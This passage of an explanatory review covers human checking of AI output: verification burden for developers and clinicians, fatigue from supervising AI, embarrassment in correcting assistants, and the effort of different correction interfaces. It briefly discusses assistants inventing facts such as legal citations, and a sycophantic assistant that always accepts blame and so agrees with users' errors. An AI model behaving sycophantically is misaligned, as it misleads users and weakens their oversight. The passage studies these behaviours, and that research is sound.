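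Some of the checking also falls on people other than the user. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it enters the shared code. *Vibe Coding* includes figures from the company Faros AI, which by May 2026 was tracking 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers had become more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than productivity.

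More code means more reviewing and more bugs per developer, but it doesn't as easily explain why each pull request led to more incidents. Perhaps the changes became riskier, or reviewers with more to read caught fewer problems. It's unclear from these company figures which happened, or how far AI was responsible. The figures do suggest that timing only the person who uses the AI can underestimate the verification burden, because a developer who saves an hour may add part of it to a colleague's workload.

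### How demanding clinicians find it

People can find a task easier even when it takes just as long. In the trial of 238 physicians, scores on a task-load questionnaire fell by 39.9 points in the DAX Copilot group and 31.7 points in the Nabla group, but only the Nabla group saved a significant amount of time. Editing a draft may feel easier than writing from scratch at the end of a long day.

A second randomised trial, also reviewed by Gong and colleagues, followed 66 practitioners for 24 weeks. Their combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points with AI drafts. The two trials are the best evidence that AI can lower clinicians' total load even when they have to edit its output.

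Gong and colleagues found 21 studies, 13 of them about note-drafting tools, covering 2,885 health professionals in total. They combined the results of similar studies where they could. The combined results are favourable, but each draws on only two or three studies.

| Measure | Studies combined | Change with AI drafts | Plausible range for the average | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 2.16 lower to 0.42 lower | Moderate |
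| Time pressure | 2 | 1.46 standard deviations lower | 2.81 lower to 0.11 lower | Low |
| Mental demand | 2 | 1.29 standard deviations lower | 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher | Very low |
| Odds of burnout | 3 | 53% lower | 75% lower to 14% lower | Low |

Mental demand is the most relevant of these measures for checking, because it covers thinking, remembering and searching, but its estimate is also the least certain. The range is wide partly because Gong and colleagues used a strict method that accounts for having only two studies. A conventional calculation would have put the reduction between 0.93 and 1.65 standard deviations. But both studies compared clinicians before and after they started using the tool, with no control group, so the strict method is probably the better choice.

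The burnout result needs a similar caveat. The average reduction is large, but Gong and colleagues calculated that a new clinic might see anything from a 94% reduction in the odds of burnout to almost a fourfold increase. The average comes from only three studies, which are too few to predict the result of a fourth with much confidence.

It's also hard to say how large the reductions in workload are, though their direction is more reliable. Gong and colleagues describe them as 14 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, but one study they include reports a fall from 221 to 118, which is impossible on that scale.

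The same is true of the emergency department study. The average NASA-TLX workload score fell from 72 to 32 out of 100 after the tool arrived, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 answered the second. The two groups were mostly different people, and everyone in the second was an active user of the tool. The hospitals also introduced a new note template at the same time, so the survey can't separate the template's effect from the AI's.

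Kashiouris and colleagues suggest another reason why clinicians might feel relieved even though editing took as long as before. Clinicians finished AI-assisted notes an average of 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones, so they may have had fewer unfinished notes to worry about.

In the Romanian hospital, staff who regularly used AI rated their documentation burden 7.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than other staff did. After Stoiacovici and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, profession, workload and attitudes, the gap shrank to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The plausible range ran from 12.1 points lower to 2.6 points higher, so the result does not rule out a useful benefit.

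A broader review, *Evidence on artificial intelligence-assisted clinical documentation and healthcare workers' emotional wellbeing* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It classed 23 of 35 studies as mainly favourable and the other 12 as mixed. The mixed results mostly involved difficulty introducing the tools, the need for editing, concerns about accuracy, and clinicians' wish to keep their own voice and autonomy. However, the review covers much of the same literature as Gong and colleagues, so it adds little independent support.

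None of this evidence isolates the effort of checking. The questionnaires measured the strain of documentation or work as a whole, and none of the 21 studies in the meta-analysis measured the effort of double-checking with a validated tool. Suppose writing a note takes a clinician 10 units of effort and editing an AI draft takes 6. The questionnaires would show a drop of 4, but not how much of the remaining 6 went to checking. If the clinician then stopped reading the drafts carefully and spent only 2 units on each, the questionnaires would show a further improvement.

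Neither of the two randomised trials measured the accuracy of the finished notes or the effects on patients, so they can't rule this out. Less strain is good for clinicians, but oversight benefits only if they still catch as many errors as before.

Most clinicians in these studies also used the tools by choice. In the emergency departments, the typical user used AI for only 16% of notes, perhaps saving it for visits where the draft would be easy to check. Workers whose employer requires AI for everything may find checking its output more tiring.

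### Why alerts and image readers give mixed results

AI systems that interpret scans or warn of danger have had less consistent effects than tools that draft text. The table shows some of the individual results that Gong and colleagues collected.

| What the AI does | Who took part | Result with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies to patients' messages | 162 physicians | Task load fell from 61 to 47 |
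| Warns of sepsis in children | 40 clinicians and nurses | NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 |
| Marks suspicious areas on prostate scans | Radiologists reading 91 cases | No significant change in NASA-TLX; reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes |
| Supports decisions about massive blood transfusions | 44 doctors and nurses in a simulation | NASA-TLX was 57, compared with 65 on paper |

Gong and colleagues suggest that drafting tools and alerts place different demands on clinicians. Clinicians edit and approve a draft, but they must check an alert's claim against the patient's condition when making a decision.

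How much work the AI replaces may matter even more. A tool that drafts a reply removes most of the writing and adds some checking. A sepsis warning removes very little work, because the clinician still has to examine the child and also has to decide whether the warning is right. The transfusion tool also supports decisions, but it replaced paper guidance that people would otherwise have had to work through, and their workload fell. This explanation fits all four results, but four studies with different tasks and designs can't confirm it.

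It would also explain the METR trial's result. Developers who know their code well do not save much time by having the AI write it, but they still have to read whatever the AI suggests.

### Mental fatigue among people who supervise AI

The main evidence that supervising AI tires office workers is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "AI brain fry". The researchers define this as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity (Werner, *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*).

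One in seven is a lot of people if the figure holds for the whole workforce. But respondents were asked whether they had ever felt this way, and six in seven said no or gave no clear yes. The definition also includes AI as the cause, so anyone who said yes was blaming AI as well as reporting fatigue.

The survey also found that AI work requiring high oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's example of high oversight is reading and interpreting text a language model has written, which is close to the checking that clinicians do.

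But oversight in this survey also included monitoring several AI agents at once. Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* quotes an engineering manager who used one tool for technical decisions and another for drafts, and kept switching between them while "double-checking every little thing". The manager's tiredness might have come from the checking, the switching or both. If switching was the main cause, the same amount of checking would be less tiring with one tool at a time.

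The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue either. Employers may be more likely to ask people with demanding jobs to supervise AI. Julie Bedard of BCG, one of the researchers, told Axios that the problem affected people regarded as high performers. Such people may already have been overworked.

Bedard also told Fortune that people were getting much more done with AI while feeling close to their mental limits. One possible explanation is that AI makes each task easier, but people may take on so many more tasks that their day becomes harder. Suppose that checking a report takes 60% of the effort of writing it. Someone who used to write five reports a day would save 40% of the effort by checking five instead, but checking ten would take 20% more effort than before. Clinicians may avoid this because their appointments limit the number of notes they have to sign, although a hospital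 could use the time saved to add appointments.

However, workers in the survey who used AI for routine and repetitive tasks reported less burnout, though not less mental fatigue, according to the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources. Burnout is a lasting exhaustion with one's work, whereas mental fatigue can come and go within a day. Someone freed from a tedious task may like the job more but still be tired after an afternoon of checking AI output, and studies that measure only burnout could miss that fatigue.

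### Does fatigue make later checks worse?

It is plausible that tired people check badly, and some workers in the BCG survey said they made more small mistakes when they felt this fatigue. But they were describing their own mistakes at work, not AI errors they had failed to notice. People may also be poor judges of either.

Gong and colleagues cite older research on automation in which people who monitored an automatic system lost track of what was happening and became worse at detecting its errors. That research supports the worry about oversight, but it does not show that fatigue is the cause, because a well-rested person can also lose track of a task that a machine is doing. None of the 21 clinical studies measured a loss of vigilance, and most followed clinicians for weeks or months without recording which errors they caught.

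People may also check less because they have come to trust the AI. In the Romanian survey, users who trusted its accuracy more checked a smaller share of its output (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking). Users who had come across a clinically relevant error checked 74% of outputs, while the rest checked 64%. Seeing an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

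Researchers could easily mistake trust in the AI for fatigue. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has some reason to expect the next one to be fine, so she may read it faster even if she isn't tired. If she caught fewer errors in the afternoon than in the morning, a researcher could not tell from this alone whether she was tired or had come to trust the drafts.

People also fail to check when neither explanation is very convincing. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that lawyers still file invented citations, even though several judges have said they should know better by now. It also describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources wrongly and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning about summaries made students more likely to check them,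 but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Reworking a hard problem may have seemed like too much effort from the start.

An experiment could test whether people miss errors because they are tired or because they trust the AI too much. Researchers could give participants a long series of drafts with errors planted at random points and let half the participants rest midway. If fatigue is the problem, those who rested should catch more of the later errors. If trust is the problem, rest should make little difference, but telling participants about an error they had missed should make them more careful at once.

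If checking tires people out, employers and designers could help by shortening sessions, assigning fewer drafts per person and building tools that make each correction easier. These changes would do much less for a rested person who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them because the last hundred were fine.

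## Is it embarrassing to correct an AI system?

Correcting an AI system can be embarrassing, although nobody seems to have measured how often this stops people from correcting a chatbot. The better evidence comes from voice assistants, whose errors make some people self-conscious, and from workplaces, where people who use AI risk looking lazy to their colleagues.

Users may be embarrassed to correct an AI system for several reasons. The traveller whose flight lands a day late may feel rude criticising something that talks like a person, or she may suspect that she caused the error with a badly worded request. If she is speaking to her phone on a train, she may not want other passengers to hear her repeat herself. If the trip is for work, reporting the error may mean admitting that she left the planning to an AI. These worries need different remedies. Typing the correction would stop other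 passengers from hearing it, but it wouldn't help if she thought the mistake was hers.

### Are people polite to computers?

Linguists use the word "face" for the self-image that people protect in conversation, their own and other people's. Telling a colleague that her figures are wrong threatens her face, so people often soften such remarks or keep them to themselves. They may do the same with a computer out of habit, even if they don't believe it has feelings. Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, suspect that face is too strong a concept for computers. They prefer simpler rules of politeness, such as giving the other party options and not imposing.

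*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports the best-known evidence of such politeness. The study tested a rule from Reeves and Nass (1996): "People are polite to those who ask questions about themselves." Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer rated it most favourably, and their answers varied less. The researchers had predicted the smaller variation because polite answers resemble one another more than honest ones do. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, gave the same result.

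The effect has not held up well since. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment with 132 people, mostly students in their early twenties. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people. The computer taught participants facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching, so a favourable rating was also the polite answer. In the original experiment, people rated the computer 5.6 out of 10 on average when they entered their ratings on that computer, and 4.5 when they used a different one. In the replication, both averages were 5.7.

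A rough calculation from the published figures puts the original gap at about 1.6 standard deviations, while the replication is consistent with a gap of at most about 0.3. Either people have changed since the 1990s or the original experiment, with only ten people in each group, greatly overstated the effect. Heyselaar favours the first explanation, arguing that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it.

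According to the preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, adults under 30 no longer respond to computers socially, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. If familiarity were the only reason people stop, those who have used computers for decades should have stopped too. Perhaps people keep the habits they formed when computers were new to them. Such a narrow age band may also stand out by chance.

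Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants assumed the two computers shared data, and so were polite on both. In that case the experiment would have missed their politeness.

None of this research tested politeness towards a current chatbot, which sounds far more like a person than a 1990s tutoring program did. The closest evidence is *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which partly replicated a 2019 experiment. Human-sounding messages still made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original. This doesn't show that people hold back criticism as a result.

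A user can also rate a system kindly while correcting its errors. The traveller could call the assistant helpful and still tell it that the flight lands on the wrong day. If politeness does affect chatbot users, it may distort their ratings more than their corrections, because only a correction improves the traveller's plan. A developer could test this by asking some users for a rating in the chat and others in a separate survey.

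### Blunt messages and feeling judged

Judging from chat logs, few people seem to worry about offending an assistant. Shao and colleagues used a model to label the Claude conversations by politeness, and it labeled 81.5% of them blunt in tone.

But the label describes a whole conversation, and many of the user's messages are requests. Someone can bluntly ask for a summary and still hesitate to say that it is wrong. Bluntness may also be a sign of haste, because leaving out "please" saves typing. A user who found an objection too awkward to write would have left nothing in the log to label. Tone is even less informative about the other worries, since a person can type "wrong date, fix it" without discomfort and still not want her manager to know that she used the assistant.

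There is more direct evidence that people feel less need to impress a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people did more to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer presented as human than one presented as a computer. *It’s only a computer* (2014) starts from a similar idea, that people in a clinical interview will be less afraid to disclose personal matters to a virtual human. If users feel the same way about chatbots, some may find it easier to correct a chatbot than a colleague.

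People don't always relax in front of a machine, though. *AI assessment changes human behavior* reports an experiment with more than 1,100 people. Participants who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human to, by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. They may have been adapting to what they thought an AI would reward. A user correcting a chatbot usually isn't being assessed, so the interview findings are probably the better guide.

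None of these studies asked people whether they felt embarrassed while correcting a chatbot. Embarrassment was also not among the four barriers that Sharma and colleagues identified in their interviews, though their framework of conversational maxims was poorly suited to identifying feelings.

### When a voice assistant mishears people

Research on voice assistants provides much better evidence that errors can make people feel bad about themselves. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) reports a controlled experiment with 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. Over a video call, each participant gave an assistant 14 prompts, such as requests to play a song or set a timer. The researchers secretly operated the assistant and made it get five replies wrong for half of the participants and one wrong for the rest.

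Participants then completed questionnaires about their mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem. Black participants who had experienced five errors were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem and a less positive mood than those who had experienced one. White participants were largely unaffected. Their self-esteem appeared to suffer, but significantly less than that of Black participants.

Black participants also rated the assistant lower when it made more errors (an average of 4.46, compared with 5.30), while white participants' ratings did not differ significantly (5.06 and 4.77).

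Black and white participants heard the same errors, so the number of mistakes can't explain the difference. Wenzel and colleagues argue that a failure to understand reminds Black users of other times people misunderstood them or looked down on the way they spoke. White users are more likely to attribute the same failure to something external.

The kind of error may matter too. In three of the five errors, the assistant replied with something like "I didn't understand what you said", which could suggest that the participant had spoken badly. In the other two, it played the wrong singer's song and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30. The experiment can't show which kind did the harm. If the harm came mainly from the failures to understand, the result may not apply to a chatbot that invents a date, since the user has less reason to take that personally.

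Black users also face more errors in practice. Wenzel and colleagues cite a 2020 test of speech recognition systems from five large companies, which got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. If errors were independent from word to word, a five-word request would be transcribed correctly 12% of the time at the higher error rate and 35% at the lower. These figures are only a rough guide to how the gap grows over a sentence, because real errors tend to cluster and a request can still work with one word wrong. Speech recognition has improved since the test, though not necessarily by the same amount for everyone.

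Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Frustration was the most common reaction to an error.

| Reported by participants | Share |
|---|---|
| Frustration when an error occurred | 77% |
| Anger when an error occurred | 52% |
| Anxiety when an error occurred | 36% |
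| Changing the way they spoke to get better results | 93% |
| Self-consciousness about having to change it | 17% |
| Attributing errors to how they had spoken | 17% |

The last two figures represent five people each. Even in a random sample of 30, a count of five would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 34% of all users. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers chose people who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. Yet most of them blamed the technology, often saying that its designers hadn't built it for their accent or vocabulary. Near the end of their paper, Mengesha and colleagues write that African Americans attribute errors "to their race rather than the system", which doesn't fit their own counts very well.

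People can feel inadequate when an AI system fails, even if they blame the technology. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Participants recognised that developers had not built the systems for people like them, yet often took the failures as a personal shortcoming. This may be because a bare "I didn't get that" is ambiguous. In workplace research that Liang and Wassink cite, women of colour tended to feel shame and blame themselves after an ambiguous slight, such as being overlooked, whereas clearer slights made them angry at the person responsible.

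Other people may also blame the user. In *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024), one participant said his grandmother's phone kept calling the wrong relatives when she asked Siri to dial. The family assumed the technology worked and told her she wasn't saying the commands properly. When they visited her, they found she had been saying them correctly. Another participant tried to order Indian spices by their English and Hindi names, and when both failed, he wondered whether he needed "accent training".

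A person who thinks she caused an error has little reason to report it. She will more likely change her accent, choose another word or stop using the voice assistant, and the developer may not learn that anything went wrong. Liang and Wassink cite a finding that about 76% of people who think using voice assistants involves too much effort and too many concerns will never return to them.

However, people who feel excluded may still be willing to help. Liang and Wassink's participants were strongly willing to help improve speech recognition, and some of those in the diary study offered to share recordings of their voices. So if these users report few errors, developers shouldn't assume that they don't care.

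None of these studies specifically recruited people with speech impairments. Some of these people may need voice control, and they may be unable to adjust their speech as 93% of the diary participants did.

### Who else can hear or see the correction?

Anyone nearby can hear a person speak to a device, and correcting it usually means repeating yourself, perhaps more loudly. In the diary study, one participant's assistant called the wrong person, which led to what he described as "an awkward moment". A call-back or a misdirected message involves someone else even if the user was alone when the error happened.

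No experiment here compared correcting an AI system in private with correcting it in front of other people, but an audience could matter. In the experiment by Wenzel and colleagues, a researcher stayed on the video call throughout with the camera off, and one statement on the self-consciousness questionnaire was "Right now I am concerned about what other people think of me." Black participants might have felt less self-conscious after the same errors if they had been alone at home.

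Typing a correction keeps people nearby from hearing it, but a colleague who shares the screen or an employer with access to the company's chat logs can still read it.

### Admitting to having used AI at work

Using AI can make people look worse to their colleagues. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* describes a "social evaluation penalty", in which observers assume that people who use AI have put in less effort, and rate them as less competent and motivated. It also cites a survey in which looking lazy was one of employees' main concerns about using AI. The penalty may extend beyond opinions, since *Inspired or entitled?* cites research in which coworkers were less willing to help people who used AI.

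*Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that these judgements fall more heavily on marginalised groups. Observers may see AI use as normal for someone from an advantaged group, but as a cover for incompetence in someone they already stereotype as less able. If so, some of the people voice assistants mishear most often also have the most to lose by admitting they use AI.

None of these papers shows that the penalty suppresses error reports. It plausibly could, because an employee who reports that an AI tool invented a figure in her analysis also reveals that she used the tool. But she can correct the figure in the chat without telling anyone. If she is hiding her use of AI, she has an extra reason to remove the error before a colleague notices it.

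The penalty might therefore lead people to correct more errors but report fewer, which would weaken the organisation's oversight even when individuals catch the errors. If 20 employees in the same company each quietly fix the same recurring error, their work is accurate, but the company has no record of the problem, and the 21st employee may miss the error.

The penalty may also fade. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that as AI tools become standard practice, observers will learn less about someone from knowing that they use them. An employer could speed this up by making clear that it expects people to use AI, since reporting an AI error would then reveal nothing unusual about the user. This won't help in a workplace that forbids AI, where admitting to using it could have worse consequences than losing a colleague's good opinion.

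### Which designs might help?

A private channel is the obvious remedy for people who are embarrassed to correct an AI system in front of others. A voice assistant could let users fix a misheard request by tapping the wrong word on a screen, and an employer could accept anonymous error reports. Neither idea appears to have been tested for its effect on embarrassment. If reports are anonymous, whoever investigates the error also can't ask the user what they were trying to do.

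In an experiment cited by Wenzel and colleagues, Cuadra and colleagues tested different ways for a voice assistant to respond to its own errors. People reacted better to "It seems like I made a mistake, what's up?", which takes the blame off the user, than to "Sorry, I didn't get that", which apologises without accepting responsibility. About a fifth of the participants spoke English as a second language, but the researchers did not analyse race, so it isn't known whether the wording helps the people most affected by errors.

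Wenzel and Kaufman go further and propose that assistants explicitly redirect blame away from the user and occasionally affirm the user's identity. Nobody has yet tested whether these messages restore self-esteem or lead to more corrections. When Wenzel and Kaufman let their 16 participants write any error message they liked, the participants mostly asked for a more useful and convenient assistant rather than a more comforting one.

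The evidence for replacing long apologies with short acknowledgements is mixed. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research on voice interfaces in cars that recommends brief, natural messages with an explanation or a status report. But they also cite a study in which assistants that accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors. A sincere apology can be short, and neither study, as they describe it, compared short apologies with long ones. For a chatbot, "You're right, the conference opens on the 14th. I've moved the flight to the 13th" accepts the correction and tells the traveller what to check. A long apology would take her more time to read without adding information, but whether the shorter reply affects embarrassment is untested.

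An apology that makes an assistant seem more intelligent could also weaken oversight. The assistant's mistake is a reason to check its next answer more carefully, but a user impressed by the apology may check it less. Accepting blame is also wrong when the user is mistaken. An assistant that always accepted blame would spare people embarrassment by agreeing with their errors, which is sycophancy.

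A better-worded apology can't do much for people whose speech an assistant regularly gets wrong, because they still have to repeat themselves. Mengesha and colleagues recommend training speech recognition on more varied voices and adapting it to each person's speech, which would reduce the number of errors.

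## Which ways of giving a correction cost the least effort?

Clicking thumbs-down takes less effort than any other way of objecting to an AI's answer, but the assistant then has to guess what went wrong, and if it guesses badly, the user has to correct it again. When only the user knows what the answer should have been, pointing at the problem or describing the change and letting the AI do the editing probably takes less effort overall. Speed alone is a poor guide because a faster method can leave more errors. In one experiment, the fastest way of correcting text left more than twice as many wrong words as the next fastest.

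### What each method tells the assistant

The traveller whose flight lands in Lisbon the day after her conference opens could object in at least six ways.

| Method | What she does | What the assistant learns | What she pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Clicks once | Something is wrong | About a second, but her plan stays as it was |
| Menu of reasons | Picks "Didn't follow my instructions" | The kind of problem, but not where it is | Reading the list and deciding which reason fits |
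| Suggested alternatives | Picks "Arrive on 13 May" | The fix, if the list contains it | Reading the options, and starting again if none is right |
| Highlight with a comment | Selects "15 May" and writes "must be the 13th" | Where the problem is and what to do about it | Selecting the text and writing a few words |
| Direct editing | Types the new date over the old one | The right value, but not the reason for it | Finding everything else that depends on the date |
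| Free text | Explains when the conference opens and when she needs to land | The reason too, so it can also move the hotel and dinner bookings | Writing the message, waiting and checking the new plan |

The table lists ways of giving a correction roughly from least to most demanding, but the order depends on the error. Typing over a wrong date is quicker than writing a comment about it if the date appears once, but not if it appears in six places.

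Information theory sets a rough upper limit on how much each action can convey. Choosing among *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore conveys at most 1 bit, a choice from eight reasons at most 3 bits, and pointing at one word in a 200-word plan at most about 7.6 bits. Pointing takes only a little longer than clicking a thumb, so in theory it can convey much more information per second.

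A low-effort correction still has to give the assistant any information it lacks. When a strong model can find an error by rereading its answer, as it can with most of those that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, a "check this again" button would work nearly as well as a paragraph of explanation. But if a traveller highlights a wrong date, such as "15 May", that shows the assistant where to look and not which date is right, so the traveller still has to supply the correct one.

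None of the experiments below tested a menu of reasons, so it's unclear whether the second click is worth asking for.

### Yes-or-no answers and written corrections

*Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of methods. In the study, 136 people reviewed written descriptions of short videos, as if checking an AI system's work. Each person had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips. Half of the descriptions were correct, and the rest each contained at least one error.

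Each participant used one of four methods throughout. One group answered yes or no when asked whether the description was correct. A second group selected the wrong words, and a third selected them and typed replacements. The fourth group responded in free text and could rewrite the description or add to it.

The researchers divided each description into components and scored answers by the fraction of components the participant handled correctly. "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor" has four components: the person, the action, the object and the place. A participant who fixed a wrong object but overlooked a wrong place would score 3/4. A yes-or-no answer scored either 1 or 0.

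Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting the wrong words. The two typing methods were slowest and did not differ significantly from each other overall. Free text had the highest average score, and the other three methods did not differ significantly from one another.

These scores slightly overstate how well free text worked, because people who typed could earn extra points for adding accurate details that the description had left out. They also overstate how well yes-or-no answers worked, because someone could answer "no" and get full marks without knowing what the error was. The scores measure how much usable information people gave, which is not quite the same as how many errors they caught.

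Free text also lost its lead in quality, falling by about two standard deviations between the first 25 clips and the last 25 and ending below selecting or replacing words. By the end, participants had sped up and were writing free text faster than others were replacing words. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people became tired or bored, and that quality held up better with the two structured methods because they kept attention on the individual words.

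This study is better evidence about fatigue than the surveys of clinicians and office workers, because it measured the quality of people's answers over time. Growing trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation, since half of the descriptions contained errors. But participants worked for extra credit and had no use for the corrected descriptions, so they may have lost interest sooner than a doctor signing her own notes would. Slower participants may also not have reached the last 25 clips, so the final scores may over-represent people who rush.

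The researchers then used the feedback to train two models to judge whether a description matched its video.

| Feedback used in training | Time it took people | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | Least | 80% | 65% |
| Selecting wrong words | Second least | 80% | 57% |
| Replacing wrong words | Most, level with free text | 84% | 68% |
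| Free text | Most, level with replacing words | 90% | 75% |

With the first model, yes-or-no answers gained 40 points and free text gained 50. With the second, yes-or-no answers gained 25 and free text 35. Marking which words were wrong worked no better than answering yes or no, even though it should give the model more information. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, and that this makes the marks less useful to the model.

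I would be a mistake to rely on the exact figures, because the test used only ten clips.

The forty per cent baseline is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so the gains over it look larger than they are. The prompts also included a person's feedback on the clip in question, so a model could score well partly by inferring the answer from that feedback.

Software can clean up a user's correction, but it can't reliably supply facts the user never gave. The researchers had a language model expand the shorter forms of feedback into full sentences before training. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when people had typed the right words, but lowered it from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no, because the language model then invented plausible but often wrong revisions.

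### Comments anchored to the text

Typing a correction into a chat is awkward partly because the user has to describe which passage she means. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with extra tools, to lower the four barriers they found in their interviews. It ran on an unmodified GPT-4o.

FeedbackGPT's main tool lets users comment on a particular passage, as they would in a shared document. They highlight text in green to keep it or in red to mark it for improvement, and can attach a comment. The comments collect in a sidebar, and FeedbackGPT adds each one to the next message with the passage it refers to.

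An undo button returns the conversation to an earlier state, so a user can try different feedback without opening a new chat and explaining everything again. When a complaint is hard to put into words, the user can answer short clarifying questions that the model generates in a panel called Feedback Huddle. If a traveller wrote that her plan felt rushed, one question might be whether she wanted fewer stops or more time at each. A split view shows the model's responses to different feedback side by side.

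FeedbackGPT also offers reusable one-click instructions, suggestions for improving a message before the user sends it, and a button that prompts the model to explain how it interpreted the feedback.

Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, in random order, for at least 20 minutes each. They chose two of three writing tasks: a fellowship application, a proposal for improving their neighbourhood and a recruitment pitch for a leadership programme in science and technology. The tasks drew on participants' own experience, so the model could not do them well without their help.

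The researchers then coded every message that gave feedback. They called a message goal-referenced if it referred to what the text was meant to achieve, and actionable if it named specific changes to make.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-referenced messages | 32% | 58% |
| Actionable messages | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded messages | 78% | 85% (not a significant change) |
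| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |
| Perceived productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Perceived quality of the output, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The gain in actionable feedback is the most certain. Based on the published standard errors, its plausible range is about 16 to 34 points, compared with 5 to 47 for goal-referenced feedback. The range for clarity is a loss of 10 points to a gain of 24, so a useful improvement is still possible.

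Messages are also hard to classify as clear or vague. Sharma and colleagues' examples of vague messages include "trim to 950 words", which specifies the length but leaves the model to decide what to cut.

Participants mostly credited the anchored comments for the improvement. One liked being able to comment on several passages without copying each one and explaining everything. Another said they felt confident that the model would leave alone the passages they had marked as good. But participants had all the tools at once, so the experiment can't show how much each tool contributed.

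Better feedback took more writing. Dividing the average message length by the share of messages that were actionable gives about 370 characters per actionable message with ChatGPT and 650 with FeedbackGPT. The increase in typing may be smaller, because FeedbackGPT automatically adds highlighted passages to the message and the character count may include them.

Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. One described "more cognitive load" from handling the comments, but also felt more productive and in control. On average, participants agreed that giving feedback was easier with FeedbackGPT (3.69 out of 5). The tools may have made each piece of feedback easier to express but also encouraged people to give more of it, so that the total work did not fall.

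It's also unclear whether the extra feedback improved the writing. Participants rated the output almost the same, and no independent judge assessed it. Participants may have needed longer to learn the tools, or GPT-4o may not have made good use of the additional detail. Short, rough feedback may also have been good enough for these tasks already.

The tools did not reduce the need to check answers either. Answers contained unverified or unsupported material in 48% of turns with FeedbackGPT and 54% with ChatGPT, a difference that was not significant. The experiment did not measure how many of these problems participants noticed. The split view could help users notice some of them, because if two versions give different dates, at least one is wrong. But if both give the same wrong date, seeing them side by side might make it more believable.

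### Choosing from suggested corrections

Liu and colleagues tested a meal app designed to save people from having to phrase corrections. On the NASA-TLX, participants rated correcting a record through the AI as easier than editing it by hand, but "through the AI" covered three methods: typing or speaking, choosing from suggested corrections, and picking a portion size from pictures.

A language model generates the suggestions by reviewing the meal record for common problems, using four separate prompts: one for other foods an item might be, one for missing ingredients, one for added fats and sauces, and one for different portions. Choosing a suggestion does not change the record until the user asks for a new version, which she can compare with the original before accepting it.

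Of the 30 participants, 22 rated the suggestions as helpful and 21 rated the portion pictures as helpful. Recognising "cooked with oil" in a list is easier than thinking to write it. But the researchers had encouraged everyone to look at the suggestions first and did not test the three methods separately, so the lower workload may have come mainly from typing or speaking.

A list can also steer people towards a wrong answer. The participants knew what was in each meal, so they could recognise the right suggestion. If the traveller's assistant offered only a morning or an evening arrival on 14 May, she might pick the morning and miss the opening session, although she would have written "the 13th" without the list. A "none of these" option with space to type would reduce this risk.

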